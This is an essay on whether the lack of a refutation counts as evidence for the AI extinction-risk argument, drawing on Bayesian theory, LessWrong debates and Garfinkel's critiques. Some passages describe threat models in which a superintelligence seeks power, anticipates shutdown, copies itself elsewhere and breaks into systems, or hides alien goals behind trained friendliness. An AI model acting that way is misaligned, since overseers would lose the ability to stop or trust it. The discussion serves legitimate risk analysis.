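# Absence of refutation as evidence for an AI risk argument

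## What it means to say that an argument has not been refuted

An AI risk argument reasons from stated premises to the conclusion that advanced artificial intelligence (AI) could cause a global catastrophe or human extinction. Proponents sometimes give as one reason for believing such an argument that nobody has refuted it. Skeptics can reply that nobody has refuted plenty of silly claims either. How much the lack of a refutation supports a claim is a general question about evidence. Philosophers and psychologists have long studied it in their work on the "argument from ignorance", which concludes that a claim is true because nobody has shown it false, or false because nobody has shown it true.

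The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio comes close to the proponents' version in *Reasoning through arguments against taking AI safety seriously* (2024). He judged that many of the "no worry" arguments he had met were intuitions with no convincing chain of reasoning behind them. He argues that because the basic case for danger is compelling and the stakes are high, people should have very strong evidence before they conclude that there is nothing to worry about. He does not infer from the weak replies that disaster is coming. One can agree with all of this and still wonder whether the weakness of the replies makes the case more likely to be right.

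### A running example

Some skeptics complain that they do not know what they are supposed to refute. Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025), in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, write that there is "no standard argument to respond to" and no single text that unifies the people worried about AI. The complaint matters here, because an argument whose premises shift whenever a critic gets close would stay unrefuted forever, and its survival would be worth nothing. So it helps to fix one version:

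1. People will build AI systems much more capable than themselves.
2. These systems will pursue goals.
3. Their goals will differ from what people want.
4. In pursuing those goals, the systems will gain power at people's expense.
5. People will not be able to correct or stop them in time.

If all five hold, the result could be a global catastrophe or human extinction.

Most published versions look roughly like this. Grace (2022), in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, starts from a similar outline, in which the economic value of goal-directed behavior is one reason to expect premise 2, and then lists the holes she sees in it. Premise 3 rests on what the philosopher Nick Bostrom calls the orthogonality thesis. *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) explains it as the idea that intelligence has no intrinsic relationship to final goals, so training a very capable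 system does not guarantee that it will care about human welfare. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) supports premise 4 by arguing that power and resources help with almost any goal, and that systems that do not seek power are likely to lose influence to those that do. *Why They Disagree* (2025), which breaks down the opinions of speakers in the debate into chains of reasoning, counts 14 chains from 12 speakers that run from misaligned goals through the pursuit of resources to the loss of humanity.

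A flaw in this argument would be a false premise or an invalid step that, if known, would remove the argument's support for its conclusion. A refutation is a published critique that competent readers correctly recognize as exposing a flaw. An argument is unrefuted if it has no refutation so far, whether or not anyone has looked for one.

An argument can be refuted even if its conclusion is true. *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* describes critics of premise 4 who found that nobody yet has a satisfactory general formalization of the claim that power is useful for almost any goal, or a formal argument for it. This means the premise lacks support, but real AI systems might still seek power. Stephens (2011), in *A Bayesian Approach to Absent Evidence Reasoning*, cites a distinction between a strong sense of "refutation", showing that a claim is false, and a weak sense, showing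 a problem with one argument for it. The definition above uses the weak sense. If the five-premise argument survives criticism, that is evidence about the danger only insofar as it is evidence that the argument is sound. If the argument turns out to be flawed, the probability of catastrophe depends on other considerations and need not be zero.

### Three situations behind one sentence

"Nobody has refuted it" can describe at least three quite different states of affairs.

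Critics may have tried and failed. Able people went through the premises and published their objections, and the objections turned out to be mistaken.

Critics may never have tried. The argument is then unrefuted in the way that an unread manuscript is free of known typos.

An argument can also count as unrefuted when a published critique has gone unanswered. Suppose a skeptic has objected to premise 3, and proponents have neither rebutted the objection nor given up the premise. The argument still counts as unrefuted because competent readers have not recognized the objection as correct, even though it may be correct.

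Critics may examine some premises of an argument much more closely than others. If they have spent years on premise 4 and barely looked at premise 5, the statement that the argument has not been refuted is true but misleading about premise 5.

### Bear tracks

Stephens uses the example of a cabin owner who wonders whether a bear came by in the night, looks out at the snow and sees no tracks. What should she now think?

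Her prior is the probability she gave to a bear's visit before looking, and her posterior is the probability she gives it afterwards. Suppose her prior is 20%, she would spot a visiting bear's tracks 90% of the time, and she mistakes something else for tracks on 2% of mornings without a bear. Over 1,000 such mornings, a bear comes on 200. She finds tracks on 180 of these and misses them on 20. On the other 800 mornings, she sees false tracks 16 times and nothing 784 times. She therefore sees no tracks on 804 mornings, and a bear has come on only 20 of them, so her posterior after seeing no tracks is about 2.5%.

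The likelihood ratio measures how much work the observation did. It is the probability of the observation if a claim is true, divided by its probability if the claim is false. For the claim that no bear came, the ratio is 98% divided by 10%, or 9.8. Bayes' theorem then takes a simple form:

posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

Odds of 4 to 1 against a bear become about 39 to 1. In *The Epistemic Weight of Silence*, Young, Madsen and Yousefi (2023) explain that a likelihood ratio above 1 should raise confidence in the claim, a ratio below 1 should lower it, and a ratio of exactly 1 should leave it unchanged.

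On the other 196 mornings the owner does see tracks, and her probability for a bear rises to about 92%. Her average posterior over all 1,000 mornings is 20%, the same as her prior. Whatever the figures, the expected value of the posterior before an observation must equal the prior, so if one outcome would raise a belief's probability, the other must lower it. Eliezer Yudkowsky, perhaps the best-known proponent of the AI risk argument, named this rule in *Conservation of Expected Evidence*, an essay on the website Read the Sequences.

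The rule implies that anyone who thought a refutation of the AI risk argument was possible, and who would have believed the argument less after seeing one, must believe it at least slightly more on learning that there is none. Skeptics sometimes resist this conclusion, but the increase can be very small. For example, someone might give the argument a 40% chance of being sound, have thought there was a 1% chance that a refutation would have appeared by now, and have been ready to lower the 40% to zero if one had. On learning that none has appeared, this person should raise the 40% to 40.4%.

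The rule also applies to proponents. If they count the lack of a refutation as support, they must be prepared to lose confidence when a good critique appears. A proponent who would dismiss any critique is reasoning like the accusers in Yudkowsky's illustration, which comes from Friedrich Spee, a priest who heard the confessions of condemned witches. Spee wrote in 1631 that accusers took an evil life as proof of a woman's guilt, and a good life as proof too, since witches pretend to be virtuous. A skeptic makes the same mistake by taking published critiques as proof that the argument is bad, and a lack of critiques as proof that it is too bad to bother with.

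### Somebody has to have looked

This all assumes that the owner of the cabin looked out the window. If she stays in bed, she will see no tracks whether or not a bear came, so the likelihood ratio is 1 and she learns nothing about the bear. Stephens therefore restricts his result to cases in which someone searched for something and did not find it. His central requirement, Genuine Evidence, is that the thing sought must be more probable if the hypothesis is true than if it is false, and this requirement fails without a search. He points out that if nobody has checked a drug for harmful side effects, the lack of known side effects is no evidence that the drug is safe.

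Looking is not always enough, either. Stephens imagines a friend staying at the cabin who likes to cover up bear tracks. The snow will then be clean whether or not a bear has been there, so a careful search is as useless as no search.

When nobody has looked for flaws in an argument, the absence of a refutation is not evidence for it. This is consistent with conservation of expected evidence, because the absence of a refutation should raise belief only if a refutation could have appeared and lowered it, and none could have appeared if nobody looked.

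Stephens's condition separates the three situations fairly well. If critics tried to refute the argument and failed, their failure supports it, provided that they were more likely to produce a recognized refutation of a flawed argument than of a sound one. If critics never tried, the lack of a refutation provides no support. An unanswered critique is harder to classify, because someone has reported a flaw but no one competent has judged whether it is real. Treating this case as a search that found nothing would ignore the reported flaw.

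What silence tells us also depends on who is silent. Harris, Corner and Hahn (2009), in *Damned by Faint Praise*, distinguish explicit negative evidence from hearing nothing at all. They tested the effect of hearing nothing with 95 Cardiff undergraduates, who judged an application to study mathematics. When the applicant's mathematics teacher wrote only that he was punctual and tried to look smart, readers lowered their rating of him. The same words from a tutor who met him once a term had no reliable effect. Readers drew a conclusion from the missing praise only when the writer would have known whether the applicant deserved it.

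Stephens cautions that his result shows which way a failed search for flaws should move belief but not how far, and that it does not settle what to believe once all the other evidence is considered. A short formula gives the size of the change, which depends mainly on how likely critics were to find a flaw if there was one.

### Fallacy or weak evidence?

Textbook authors have mostly been harsher on arguments from ignorance. Cummings (2020) collects their verdicts in *Arguing from Ignorance*. Robinson wrote in 1971 that ignorance is a good ground for suspending judgment "but not for taking a side", and Kelley in 2014 compared turning ignorance into knowledge to turning brass into gold. The stock example is "Ghosts exist, because nobody has proven that they don't." The textbooks are right as a matter of deductive logic, because a claim that nobody has proved false may still be false.

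But people use the same form of reasoning every day and are often right to. Cummings reads a timetable for the Belfast to Dublin train, finds no mention of Newry, and concludes that the train does not stop there. She considers such an inference legitimate when the body of information is complete, as people expect a timetable to be, and someone has searched it extensively.

If read strictly, those conditions would rule out almost any inference from a lack of refutations, because nobody has a complete record of an argument's flaws. The psychologists Mike Oaksford and Ulrike Hahn replaced the yes-or-no test with one of degree, and in *A Bayesian approach to the argument from ignorance* (2004) they hold that the textbook examples are "not unsound but simply weak". The strength of such an argument depends on how plausible the claim was beforehand and on how much more likely the evidence would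 be if the claim were true than if it were false. Hahn and Oaksford (2006), in *A Normative Theory of Argument Strength*, attribute the weakness of the ghost argument to both factors, since we do not trust our tests to detect ghosts and hardly believed in ghosts to begin with. Bertrand Russell's china teapot, which orbits the Sun and is too small to see from Earth, is the limiting case. Observers will find nothing whether or not the teapot is there, so the likelihood ratio is 1.

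Many philosophers would say instead that the believer in ghosts has illegitimately shifted the burden of proof. Hahn, Oaksford and Bayindir (2005), in *How Convinced Should We Be by Negative Evidence?*, reply that this labels the mistake without explaining it. Missing evidence is sometimes a good reason for a belief, and whoever offers a good reason has met the burden. We still need the probabilities to explain why it is a bad reason to believe in ghosts.

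### What the experiments found

Oaksford and Hahn also tested whether ordinary people weigh negative evidence in this graded way. In their 2004 experiment, participants read short dialogues on two topics, one about a drug's side effects, and judged how convinced a character should be. The dialogues varied in how much evidence the speaker cited (one test or 50) and how strongly the listener already believed the conclusion. Both factors shifted participants' judgments in the direction Bayes' theorem predicts, and participants found positive arguments ("the drug is toxic, because a toxic effect was observed") more convincing than negative ones.

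Hahn and colleagues repeated the exercise in 2005 with 73 students and staff at Cardiff University and four new topics, including the privatization of public transport. This time they varied the reliability of the source, using, for example, either a research body or passersby in a television street interview. Ratings ran from 0 to 10.

| What varied | Mean ratings |
|---|---|
| Reliable or unreliable source | 5.58 and 3.21 |
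| Positive or negative argument | 4.53 and 4.27 |
| Stronger or weaker prior belief | 4.47 and 4.32 |

All three differences were statistically significant, but the source mattered far more than whether the argument was positive or negative. The result is less relevant to missing refutations than it looks, because in the negative versions a speaker argued that privatization was *not* beneficial, which is closer to an open denial than to silence.

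Their second experiment is more relevant because it examined the form of the ghost argument, which infers that something is so from the lack of a denial. "Nobody has shown the AI risk argument to be unsound, so it is sound" has this form. Hahn and colleagues use the example of a staff picnic to explain why such an argument can be reasonable. The organizer says that Smith hasn't said he's not coming. This is no reason to expect Smith if nobody has replied to the invitation yet, but if everybody has replied, it means he is coming. Between these extremes, confidence that he is coming should grow with the number of replies.

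The 72 undergraduates in this experiment judged inferences about a book on a library shelf, a train stop, a hospital procedure and a secret treaty, drawn from what a catalogue, a timetable, medical notes or newspapers did or did not state. They rated inferences from missing evidence as weaker than straightforward positive ones. Inferences of the ghost form ("the catalogue doesn't say it's out, so it's there") averaged 3.36 out of 10, which was significantly above zero, but zero was the bottom of the scale. The differences between topics are more informative. For the library book, the ghost form scored 6.16, against 4.0 for the more ordinary inference that the book is absent because the catalogue doesn't list it as present. The ghost form scored lower than the ordinary one for the train stop and the hospital procedure, and there was no significant difference for the treaty.

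People at one university made these judgments about what ought to convince a listener, which doesn't show that the judgments are correct. The judgments do count against the view that the form alone makes an argument bad, since people found the same form fairly good for a library catalogue and poor elsewhere. A missing refutation of the AI risk argument is like Smith's missing apology, in that its value as evidence depends on how many of the people who could have spotted a flaw have replied.

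## The case that surviving criticism supports the argument

Some proponents think that enough people have replied by now. In *The failure of counter-arguments argument* (2013), a post on the forum LessWrong, Stuart Armstrong asks how readers can tell whether a persuasive piece of writing by Karl Marx, a creationist or Yudkowsky is sound. Science can test creationism and history has tested Marx, but neither check is available yet for AI risk, and even clever readers can miss a subtle error or a doubtful premise. Armstrong suggests looking at how well the argument has withstood criticism. Opposing experts presumably know the subject and want to expose the argument's weak points. If their criticisms succeed, or if defenders have to keep patching the argument, it is probably flawed. If the criticisms keep failing, that doesn't prove the argument is sound, but Armstrong considers it "good Bayesian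 evidence" that it is.

He considers this evidence much stronger than anything in the argument itself. A reader who can't find a flaw learns only that they can't find one, whereas the failure of counterarguments means that many smart and knowledgeable people have thought hard about the argument and failed to refute it. *Epistemic Learned Helplessness* (2019), an essay on the blog Slate Star Codex, supports the point about the individual reader. It argues that if false arguments sound just as convincing as true ones, finding an argument convincing is no evidence for it. But the same worry applies to judging counterarguments, because someone who can't tell good arguments from bad ones may also be unable to tell a failed critique from a successful one.

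Armstrong estimates that the AI risk argument gets 30% of its strength from its content and 70% from the failure of counterarguments. He doesn't say what these percentages measure, but one natural reading uses likelihood ratios. Suppose the content and the critics' failures together multiply the odds that the argument is sound by 100. Since likelihood ratios multiply, a 30/70 split gives the content a factor of about 4 (100 to the power 0.3) and the failures a factor of about 25 (100 to the power 0.7). Someone who started at 10% would then reach 31% after reading the argument and 92% after learning that its critics had failed. On these figures, the case for believing the argument depends heavily on whether its critics really tried to refute it.

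Armstrong would have set the second share higher if the most prominent people in AI had already taken "a really good swing" at the argument. Some of them have since joined the debate. Bengio has debated the subject many times with Yann LeCun, a skeptic and fellow pioneer of modern AI. Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel Prize for his work on neural networks, has put the chance that AI causes human extinction at 10% to 20%, according to Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026).

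Armstrong wanted to see leading researchers try to refute the argument and fail. Hinton and Bengio instead came to share the worry, which is a different kind of evidence, and LeCun remains unpersuaded.

### An older version

John Stuart Mill made a similar case in *On Liberty* (1859). He held that our best-supported beliefs have no safeguard except "a standing invitation to the whole world to prove them unfounded". He thought even Newton's physics would deserve less confidence if nobody were allowed to question it.

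Mill grants this confidence whether nobody accepts the invitation or somebody does and fails, although he adds that we remain far from certain in both cases. His standard is a reasonable test of whether a belief's holders have behaved well, but it is too generous as a measure of evidence, because we learn nothing about a belief's flaws from an invitation that nobody accepts. Armstrong's version is stricter because it requires critics to have tried. Mill's example also shows how long a flaw can last under open challenge. Newton published his laws of motion in 1687, and Einstein did not show until 1905 that they break down at speeds close to that of light.

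### Would a good critique have appeared?

Commenters on Armstrong's post raised most of the important objections. One asked whether he was assuming that effective criticisms, if they existed, would appear where people could find them. Armstrong said he was, and that he thought the assumption was reasonable. The commenter replied that whoever controls a discussion can let in only the bad criticisms.

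That is a real danger on a single forum, but nobody controls the whole debate about AI, and skeptics publish in newspapers and on their own sites. A second reader had a better explanation for the shortage of good critiques. In 2013 much of the case for AI risk was available only in inconvenient formats, and parts of it required reading half of a very long series of essays by Yudkowsky. Critics may have had no good statement of the argument to criticize. Armstrong conceded the point and said time would tell whether better counterarguments developed.

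Another reader complained that Armstrong never stated the argument he was defending and had only linked to a long document by Yudkowsky with no clear thesis. Barnett and colleagues made much the same complaint in 2025. It weakens Armstrong's evidence because, if the critics were addressing different arguments, each argument may have survived only one critique.

Some readers also doubted that anyone should rely on critics at all. One thought it was still best to check an argument directly, partly because people can fake the signs of having survived criticism. This reader's example was Svante Arrhenius, the chemist who predicted global warming from greenhouse gases. Anyone reading his paper could look for mistakes in the mathematics and check its assumptions against outside sources. Armstrong agreed about the outside sources but thought individuals overrate their own brainpower. He said a large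 group of experts is more likely than an individual to find a flaw, unless politics has thoroughly corrupted the field.

### Who decides that a critique has failed?

Armstrong was asked whether the counterarguments were objectively unconvincing or had merely failed to convince him, and he admitted it was the latter. The critics had committed no logical fallacies, so he had no objective standard to apply. He therefore claims only that if someone judges that the critics have failed, they should become more confident in the argument.

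The obvious problem is that creationists also judge that their critics have failed. Armstrong first answered that creationists have well-known failings and that he was looking for methods rational people could use. His questioner replied that people who want to be rational are the ones who need the warning, because the method is least reliable when they already hold the belief strongly. Armstrong agreed that this was an issue.

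Proponents' bias can greatly weaken the evidence their verdicts provide. Suppose a committed proponent would dismiss 99% of mistaken critiques and 90% of correct ones. The proponent's verdict that a critique has failed then has a likelihood ratio of only 1.1, so it is very weak evidence that the critique was mistaken. One commenter supported this objection with research on the "backfire effect", in which evidence against a belief makes people hold it more firmly. Another replied that, as far as they knew, nobody had ever replicated the effect. But the objection requires only an ordinary reluctance to change one's mind.

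Skeptics also report finding no good arguments on the other side. *Most arguments for AI Doom are either bad or weak*, another LessWrong post, sorts every argument for catastrophe that its author knows into those two groups. The bad ones are long lists of claims with little evidence, and the weak ones are loose inferences from the fact that powerful systems can be unpredictable. The author still puts the chance of doom at 2% to 20%, which many people outside the forum would find alarming. Proponents and skeptics are reading much of the same literature.

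Armstrong suggested a possible test. Someone could take an unconvinced person through the argument, a rebuttal and the reply to it, asking at each stage whether the rebuttal worked, regardless of what that person thought of the conclusion. The verdict would then at least come from people with less invested in the argument.

### A hundred copies of one objection

It is also unclear how to count failed criticisms. One commenter noted that a computer could generate millions of incoherent attacks on creationism without making creationism any more credible. The commenter also thought that if a hundred experts made the same flawed objection, each one after the first few would add very little evidence. Armstrong disagreed, arguing that the repetition would be a sign that the experts couldn't find a better objection. The commenter answered that experts of one type might all notice the same obvious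 problem and feel no need to look further, in which case rebutting their objection would not address any deeper flaw.

Armstrong's reading is fair if the experts hear the rebuttal, accept it, return to the argument and still find nothing wrong. But if they each make one remark and go back to their own work, a hundred of them have together done only one shallow search, because they are correlated critics who tend to catch and miss the same flaws. Another commenter put this in terms of probability, arguing that if two counterarguments overlap and the first has already failed, the failure of the second may not change the probability of catastrophe.

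Armstrong cites the replies that he and Yudkowsky wrote to a critique by Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell. He says they mainly repeated earlier answers with a different emphasis, and that after a few such exchanges replying becomes "a kind of paint-by-numbers process". He takes this as a sign of the argument's strength. But the old answers may keep working because critics keep making the same objections, in which case the later failures add little evidence beyond the first. Outsiders may also struggle to tell whether a reply restates the argument with a new emphasis or patches it, and Armstrong's own test treats patching as strong evidence of a flaw.

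### The failure to convince

The most serious objection in the thread is that if experts' failure to refute the argument is evidence for it, then their remaining unconvinced is evidence against it. Armstrong agreed, again citing conservation of expected evidence, but called this a small worry because he saw many reasons to suspect that experts were not being rational about AI risk. He thought proponents should be troubled only by experts who had seriously engaged with the argument and still rejected it, and he could think of just one, the economist Robin Hanson.

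The two kinds of evidence need to go into the same calculation. Experts who examine an argument might accept it, come to regard it as refuted, or do neither. Suppose the chances are as follows (the figures are only an illustration):

| What the experts do | If the argument is sound | If it is flawed |
|---|---|---|
| Accept it | 50% | 10% |
| Regard it as refuted | 5% | 50% |
| Neither | 45% | 40% |

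Someone who knows only that the experts do not regard the argument as refuted should use a likelihood ratio of 95% to 50%, or 1.9, which nearly doubles the odds that it is sound. Someone who also knows that the experts have not accepted it should use 45% to 40%, or about 1.1, which removes most of the support. A proponent who reports that nobody has refuted the argument, but omits that many experts don't accept it, therefore makes the evidence look stronger than it is.

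People disagree about how far experts have accepted the argument. In *Bentham's Bulldog is wrong about AI risk*, Max Harms of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which Yudkowsky co-founded, criticized a blogger's skeptical review of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. A commenter objected that the median expert in a 2024 survey of thousands of AI researchers had put the probability of doom at only 5%, and that expert forecasters put it below 1%.

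A figure of 5% shows that the typical expert does not expect a catastrophe, but not that they have found a flaw in the argument. Someone could think each of the five premises more likely true than false, giving each a 55% chance if the earlier ones are true, and still arrive at about 5% for all five. The forecasters' figure of below 1% is harder to explain this way because it would require an average of less than 40% per premise.

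### Three popular counterarguments

Philosophers have recently begun to examine the critics' arguments more formally. In *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025) rewrote three counterarguments common in the media as premises and conclusions, tested each step, and found all three inadequate.

The first criticism is that talk of existential risk distracts from the harm AI does now. Critics say it feeds hype and investment, lets technology executives dominate policy, and draws the attention of companies and politicians to the future. Swoboda and colleagues judge these claims largely unsupported. For example, the success of ChatGPT is a simpler explanation for the surge in investment, and California's governor signed bills on deepfakes while vetoing one aimed at catastrophic risk.

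According to the argument from human frailty, AI is dangerous only in combination with human recklessness, ignorance or malice, and since we have good reason to reduce those anyway, we need not devote many resources to scenarios about superintelligence. The paper replies that society could do both, and that working out which frailties matter most may require studying the extreme scenarios. If defenders stretch "frailty" to cover every human failure behind a disaster, the argument's central premise becomes trivially true and offers no guidance.

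According to the checkpoints argument, people will have several chances to stop a dangerous system before it can destroy them. They can decline to build it, keep it away from weapons, or switch it off. Swoboda and colleagues find the later checkpoints unconvincing because a superintelligence could anticipate a shutdown, copy itself elsewhere and break into the systems it needed. They think declining to build it is a more promising checkpoint, but doubt that people would recognize the danger in time or agree to stop. No leading lab joined the six-month pause that an open letter called for in 2023.

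These three failures give Armstrong less evidence than they seem to. The distraction argument concerns the effects of talking about the risk, so it could be entirely correct even if all five premises of the AI risk argument were true. The frailty argument is mostly about where to spend money. If a critique was never going to expose a flaw, its failure to expose one provides no support. Only the checkpoints argument directly challenges a premise. It disputes the fifth, that people will not be able to correct or stop the systems in time (declining to build them would also make the first premise false). The paper's verdict on this argument is also the mildest of the three, that it "faces significant challenges".

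The paper selects these arguments for their popularity and notes that hardly any scholarly work develops the skeptics' position rigorously, so rebutting the popular versions is a modest test. One author works at the Future of Life Institute, which organized the 2023 letter, so not everyone judging the arguments was neutral.

### Later versions and their track record

Armstrong's reasoning is still common on LessWrong. In a 2025 comment on Noosphere89's post *But Have They Engaged With The Arguments?* (2025), a user called Raemon described being hesitant at first because clever people might make a complicated case sound convincing without its being true. Raemon changed their mind over four years, partly because the replies they read from critics, including Hanson, didn't seem to address the main points. A commenter on Armstrong's post had likewise found Yudkowsky's side of his debate with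 Hanson unremarkable, and thought Hanson's objections did more to support it. Hanson studied the argument and rejected it, which is some evidence against it, but the fact that these readers found his objections weak is some evidence in its favor.

Raemon has since found critics who address most of the real points, and thinks that some of them reframe the problem usefully but that none shows the risk is small. Noosphere89 accepted that bad replies are evidence for the argument but thought they were very limited evidence, because the people who stay in such a debate are not a random sample.

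Other commenters go further and claim that proponents have rebutted every objection and that nobody has refuted the rebuttals. An undergraduate who had compiled a list of skeptical arguments replied sensibly that nobody should be 100% sure of a rebuttal, so even an objection with a good reply should lower one's confidence in the argument a little. A long list of such objections could lower it noticeably, if they are not all versions of the same one.

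One LessWrong user who named the lack of good counterarguments as among the biggest reasons to worry about AI asked how well this rule of thumb had worked in the past. The user wanted examples of solid arguments that had seemed ridiculous to most people and had met only weak replies. Readers offered germ theory and plate tectonics as successes, and phlogiston and cold fusion as failures. Lists like these can't provide a success rate, because people remember the ridiculed ideas that won, and once an idea has lost, it is hard to recall how good the case against it looked at the time.

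Three of the individual cases are more informative. During the development of the atomic bomb, physicists worried that an explosion might ignite the atmosphere. This would have sounded absurd to outsiders. The answer was another calculation, and nearly all of the very few people who could check it were working on the bomb.

Another reader proposed the example of Malthus, who argued that population growth would outrun the food supply. According to this reader, before birth rates began to fall in richer countries, Malthus's opponents could say little more than that things would somehow be fine. A third case was Bertrand Russell's argument during the Cold War that nuclear weapons left humanity a choice between extinction, barbarism and world government. The user who asked the question couldn't find any counterarguments from the time.

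Both predictions failed because of developments that the arguments had left out and critics had not described in advance. The same user had dismissed "humanity will figure it out" as too vague an answer to the AI risk argument. That answer is vague and refutes nothing, but Malthus's opponents had little more to offer and turned out to be right.

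## The case that survival shows little

### Hardly anyone had looked

Armstrong's evidence depends on able critics having tried and failed to refute the argument. Five years after his post, Ben Garfinkel doubted that many had tried. In *How sure are we about this AI stuff?* (2018), a talk at an effective altruism conference, he said that the published case for a catastrophic AI accident consisted mostly of Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014), Yudkowsky's essays and a handful of shorter pieces making similar points. He said there was even less substantive written criticism of it. Many people had expressed doubts or dismissed the argument, but very few skeptical experts had explained in writing, point by point, where they thought it went wrong.

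Garfinkel didn't expect this to correct itself. Skeptical AI researchers generally wouldn't take the time to read everything and explain their disagreement, and people outside the field worried about sounding ignorant if they objected. Events couldn't refute the argument either, since the long-run future hasn't happened yet. The people who knew the argument best were few and mostly sympathetic to it. Garfinkel estimated that probably fewer than a hundred people worldwide were working on AI safety or governance with the very long term in mind.

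If he was right, the lack of a refutation in 2018 was very weak evidence for the argument. He did say that many AI researchers, perhaps most, dismissed the argument after seeing a summary of it, and that proponents should take this seriously. Such a dismissal is some evidence against the argument, but it isn't a failed attempt at refutation, so it doesn't add to the criticism the argument has survived.

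Garfinkel also offered some of the missing criticism himself. In the usual story, a single AI system suddenly becomes far more capable than anything else, its designers give it a simple goal, such as making paperclips, and it pursues that goal with ruinous results. He pointed out that in machine learning, developers usually choose a goal or a form of feedback first, and the system becomes more capable as it trains on it. Systems also learn behavior too subtle for anyone to specify, such as recognizing faces or flying a helicopter, so it isn't obvious why they couldn't learn human preferences. He warned his audience that he was not a technical researcher, and he referred them to earlier writing by Katja Grace and Paul Christiano on sudden jumps in capability.

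He developed these doubts in an interview with the careers organization 80,000 Hours, which Lempel, Wiblin and Harris (2020) published as *Ben Garfinkel on scrutinising classic AI risk arguments*. He concentrated on *Superintelligence*, as the most influential and fully worked-out version. He thought capabilities would probably grow gradually, giving people time to fix problems, and that making a system capable and giving it the right goals would tend to go together. He added that even if most conceivable AI designs would be destructive, that is little evidence of what designs engineers will actually arrive at.

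Garfinkel was no more satisfied with the newer arguments. One of them concerns "mesa-optimization", in which training produces a system that pursues goals of its own instead of the ones it was trained on. He thought nobody had yet worked out this argument in enough detail. He ended his slides by arguing that if effective altruists had missed important problems with the classic arguments until recently, they should also worry about their ability to assess new ones.

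### Overextended or wrong?

Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher who summarized the interview for a newsletter, was himself worried about AI but largely agreed with Garfinkel's criticisms of Bostrom's model. *Superintelligence* had been in print for six years, and one careful reader could still raise objections that Shah mostly accepted. This is better evidence than anything in the 2018 talk that few people had looked hard for flaws in the book's argument.

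Shah still thought AI had a non-trivial chance of threatening humanity's existence, even without a solid argument for it, because he classed AI with new intelligent species as well as with new technologies. Somebody asked which species he meant, since orangutans, octopuses and New Caledonian crows are intelligent and threaten nobody. Shah narrowed the category to species more intelligent than humans, and had in mind what humans have done to less intelligent species. This may be a sensible prior, but someone who relies on it is no longer relying on the fact that the argument has survived.

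Søren Elverlin was less willing to concede. He recorded 80 minutes of video for an AI safety reading group, arguing that several of the arguments Garfinkel criticized don't appear in *Superintelligence* or in the debate between Yudkowsky and Hanson. He complained that an interview is a poor medium for this kind of criticism, because speakers can't place each qualifier carefully and listeners can't tell which passage they mean. Howie Lempel, the interviewer, pointed him to Garfinkel's written versions. Elverlin had seen them but set them aside early on, which he now thought might have been a mistake. Lempel doubted he would have time to watch the videos.

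If Elverlin is right, some of Garfinkel's criticisms don't apply to the original texts, and those texts have received even less relevant scrutiny than it seemed. The exchange is a fair example of the problem, since both men cared enough about the question to record long discussions of it and still struggled to get through each other's material.

Another commenter thought the old arguments were overextended but not wrong. In this view, intelligence doesn't guarantee good goals and power helps with most goals, but early writers treated these abstract points as nearly the whole case. Later writers added the missing assumptions, much as researchers in a young science fill in a rough picture. The commenter thought this should raise confidence that the basic issues had been dealt with correctly.

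Garfinkel replied that he didn't dispute either abstract point. He thought they came nowhere near establishing a high level of risk, although many presentations had treated them as nearly sufficient. He was more critical of the assumption that progress would be sudden, extreme and concentrated in one place. If such progress is unlikely, he said, the classic arguments contain a mistaken premise and not just an insufficient one.

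So the two largely agreed about the contents of the old argument and differed over what to call its fault. But if true premises don't support the conclusion, the argument has an invalid step, which is a flaw. The commenter's better point is that someone can repair the argument. The five-premise version, for example, doesn't need a sudden jump. But a repaired argument has been open to refutation for less time. The years in which nobody refuted *Superintelligence* are not evidence for a premise added later.

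Garfinkel used the term "justification drift" for a community's interest in AI staying constant while its reasons change, and he compared it to a check engine light. One way to tell drift from legitimate repair is to see whether anyone's confidence fell when the old argument lost a premise. At least one listener lowered their estimate of the chance, under certain assumptions, of a leap to vastly superhuman AI within six months, from 10% to 30% before the interview to 5% to 20% afterwards.

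All of this describes criticism up to 2020. Critics have written more since then, and Garfinkel has reviewed Joseph Carlsmith's report on power-seeking AI. Hear This Idea's *Ben Garfinkel on AI Governance* links to both the report and the review.

### An argument that fits any outcome

More critics won't help if nothing they could find would count against the argument. Barnett and colleagues make this criticism of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the book by Yudkowsky and Nate Soares. Barnett and colleagues have a large stake in the answer because they founded Mechanize, a company that hopes to automate all valuable work. The book's thesis is that AIs trained by anything like today's methods will end up with alien preferences, and that once they are more powerful than people, they will kill everyone as a side effect of pursuing those preferences.

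Barnett and colleagues call Yudkowsky and Soares's theory "functionally unfalsifiable" because it makes no testable predictions about the systems that come before superintelligence. They say that the two were writing about AI well before language models existed, but did not foresee them or how easily developers would get such capable systems to behave in a friendly way. When the evidence appeared, Yudkowsky and Soares said that their theories had been compatible with it all along.

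The book does explain why friendly chatbots shouldn't reassure anyone. Developers trained them to sound friendly, so their friendliness reveals little about their motives. Barnett and colleagues answer that one could say the same about anybody. A coworker who brings homemade cookies to the office might be planning to poison everyone, but nobody takes that possibility seriously without specific evidence of a plot. They call the method closer to theology than to science. In their view, belief in a flat Earth doesn't count as theology, because it at least starts from observations.

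If they are right, the argument's survival is worth no more than the failure to spot Russell's teapot.

The charge that the theory is compatible with every outcome is overstated, though, because Barnett and colleagues also say that friendly chatbots are evidence against it. They point out that millions of people use AI every day and rarely if ever catch it plotting to kill everyone, the behavior the theory "would most naturally predict". The two complaints are more consistent if the first is about Yudkowsky and Soares, who by this account refuse to concede when the evidence goes against them.

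Yudkowsky and Soares say where to look for evidence. In the online supplement to their book, *Aren't developers regularly making their AIs nice and safe and obedient?* contrasts an AI that deeply wants to help with one whose stranger drives coincide with helpfulness under typical conditions. Both would be helpful under those conditions, so only unusual cases can distinguish them. Another entry, *Why would an AI steer toward anything other than what it was trained to steer toward?*, describes a chatbot's friendliness as the current balancing point of many internal forces. They write that what matters is what those forces would make the system pursue once it was superintelligent.

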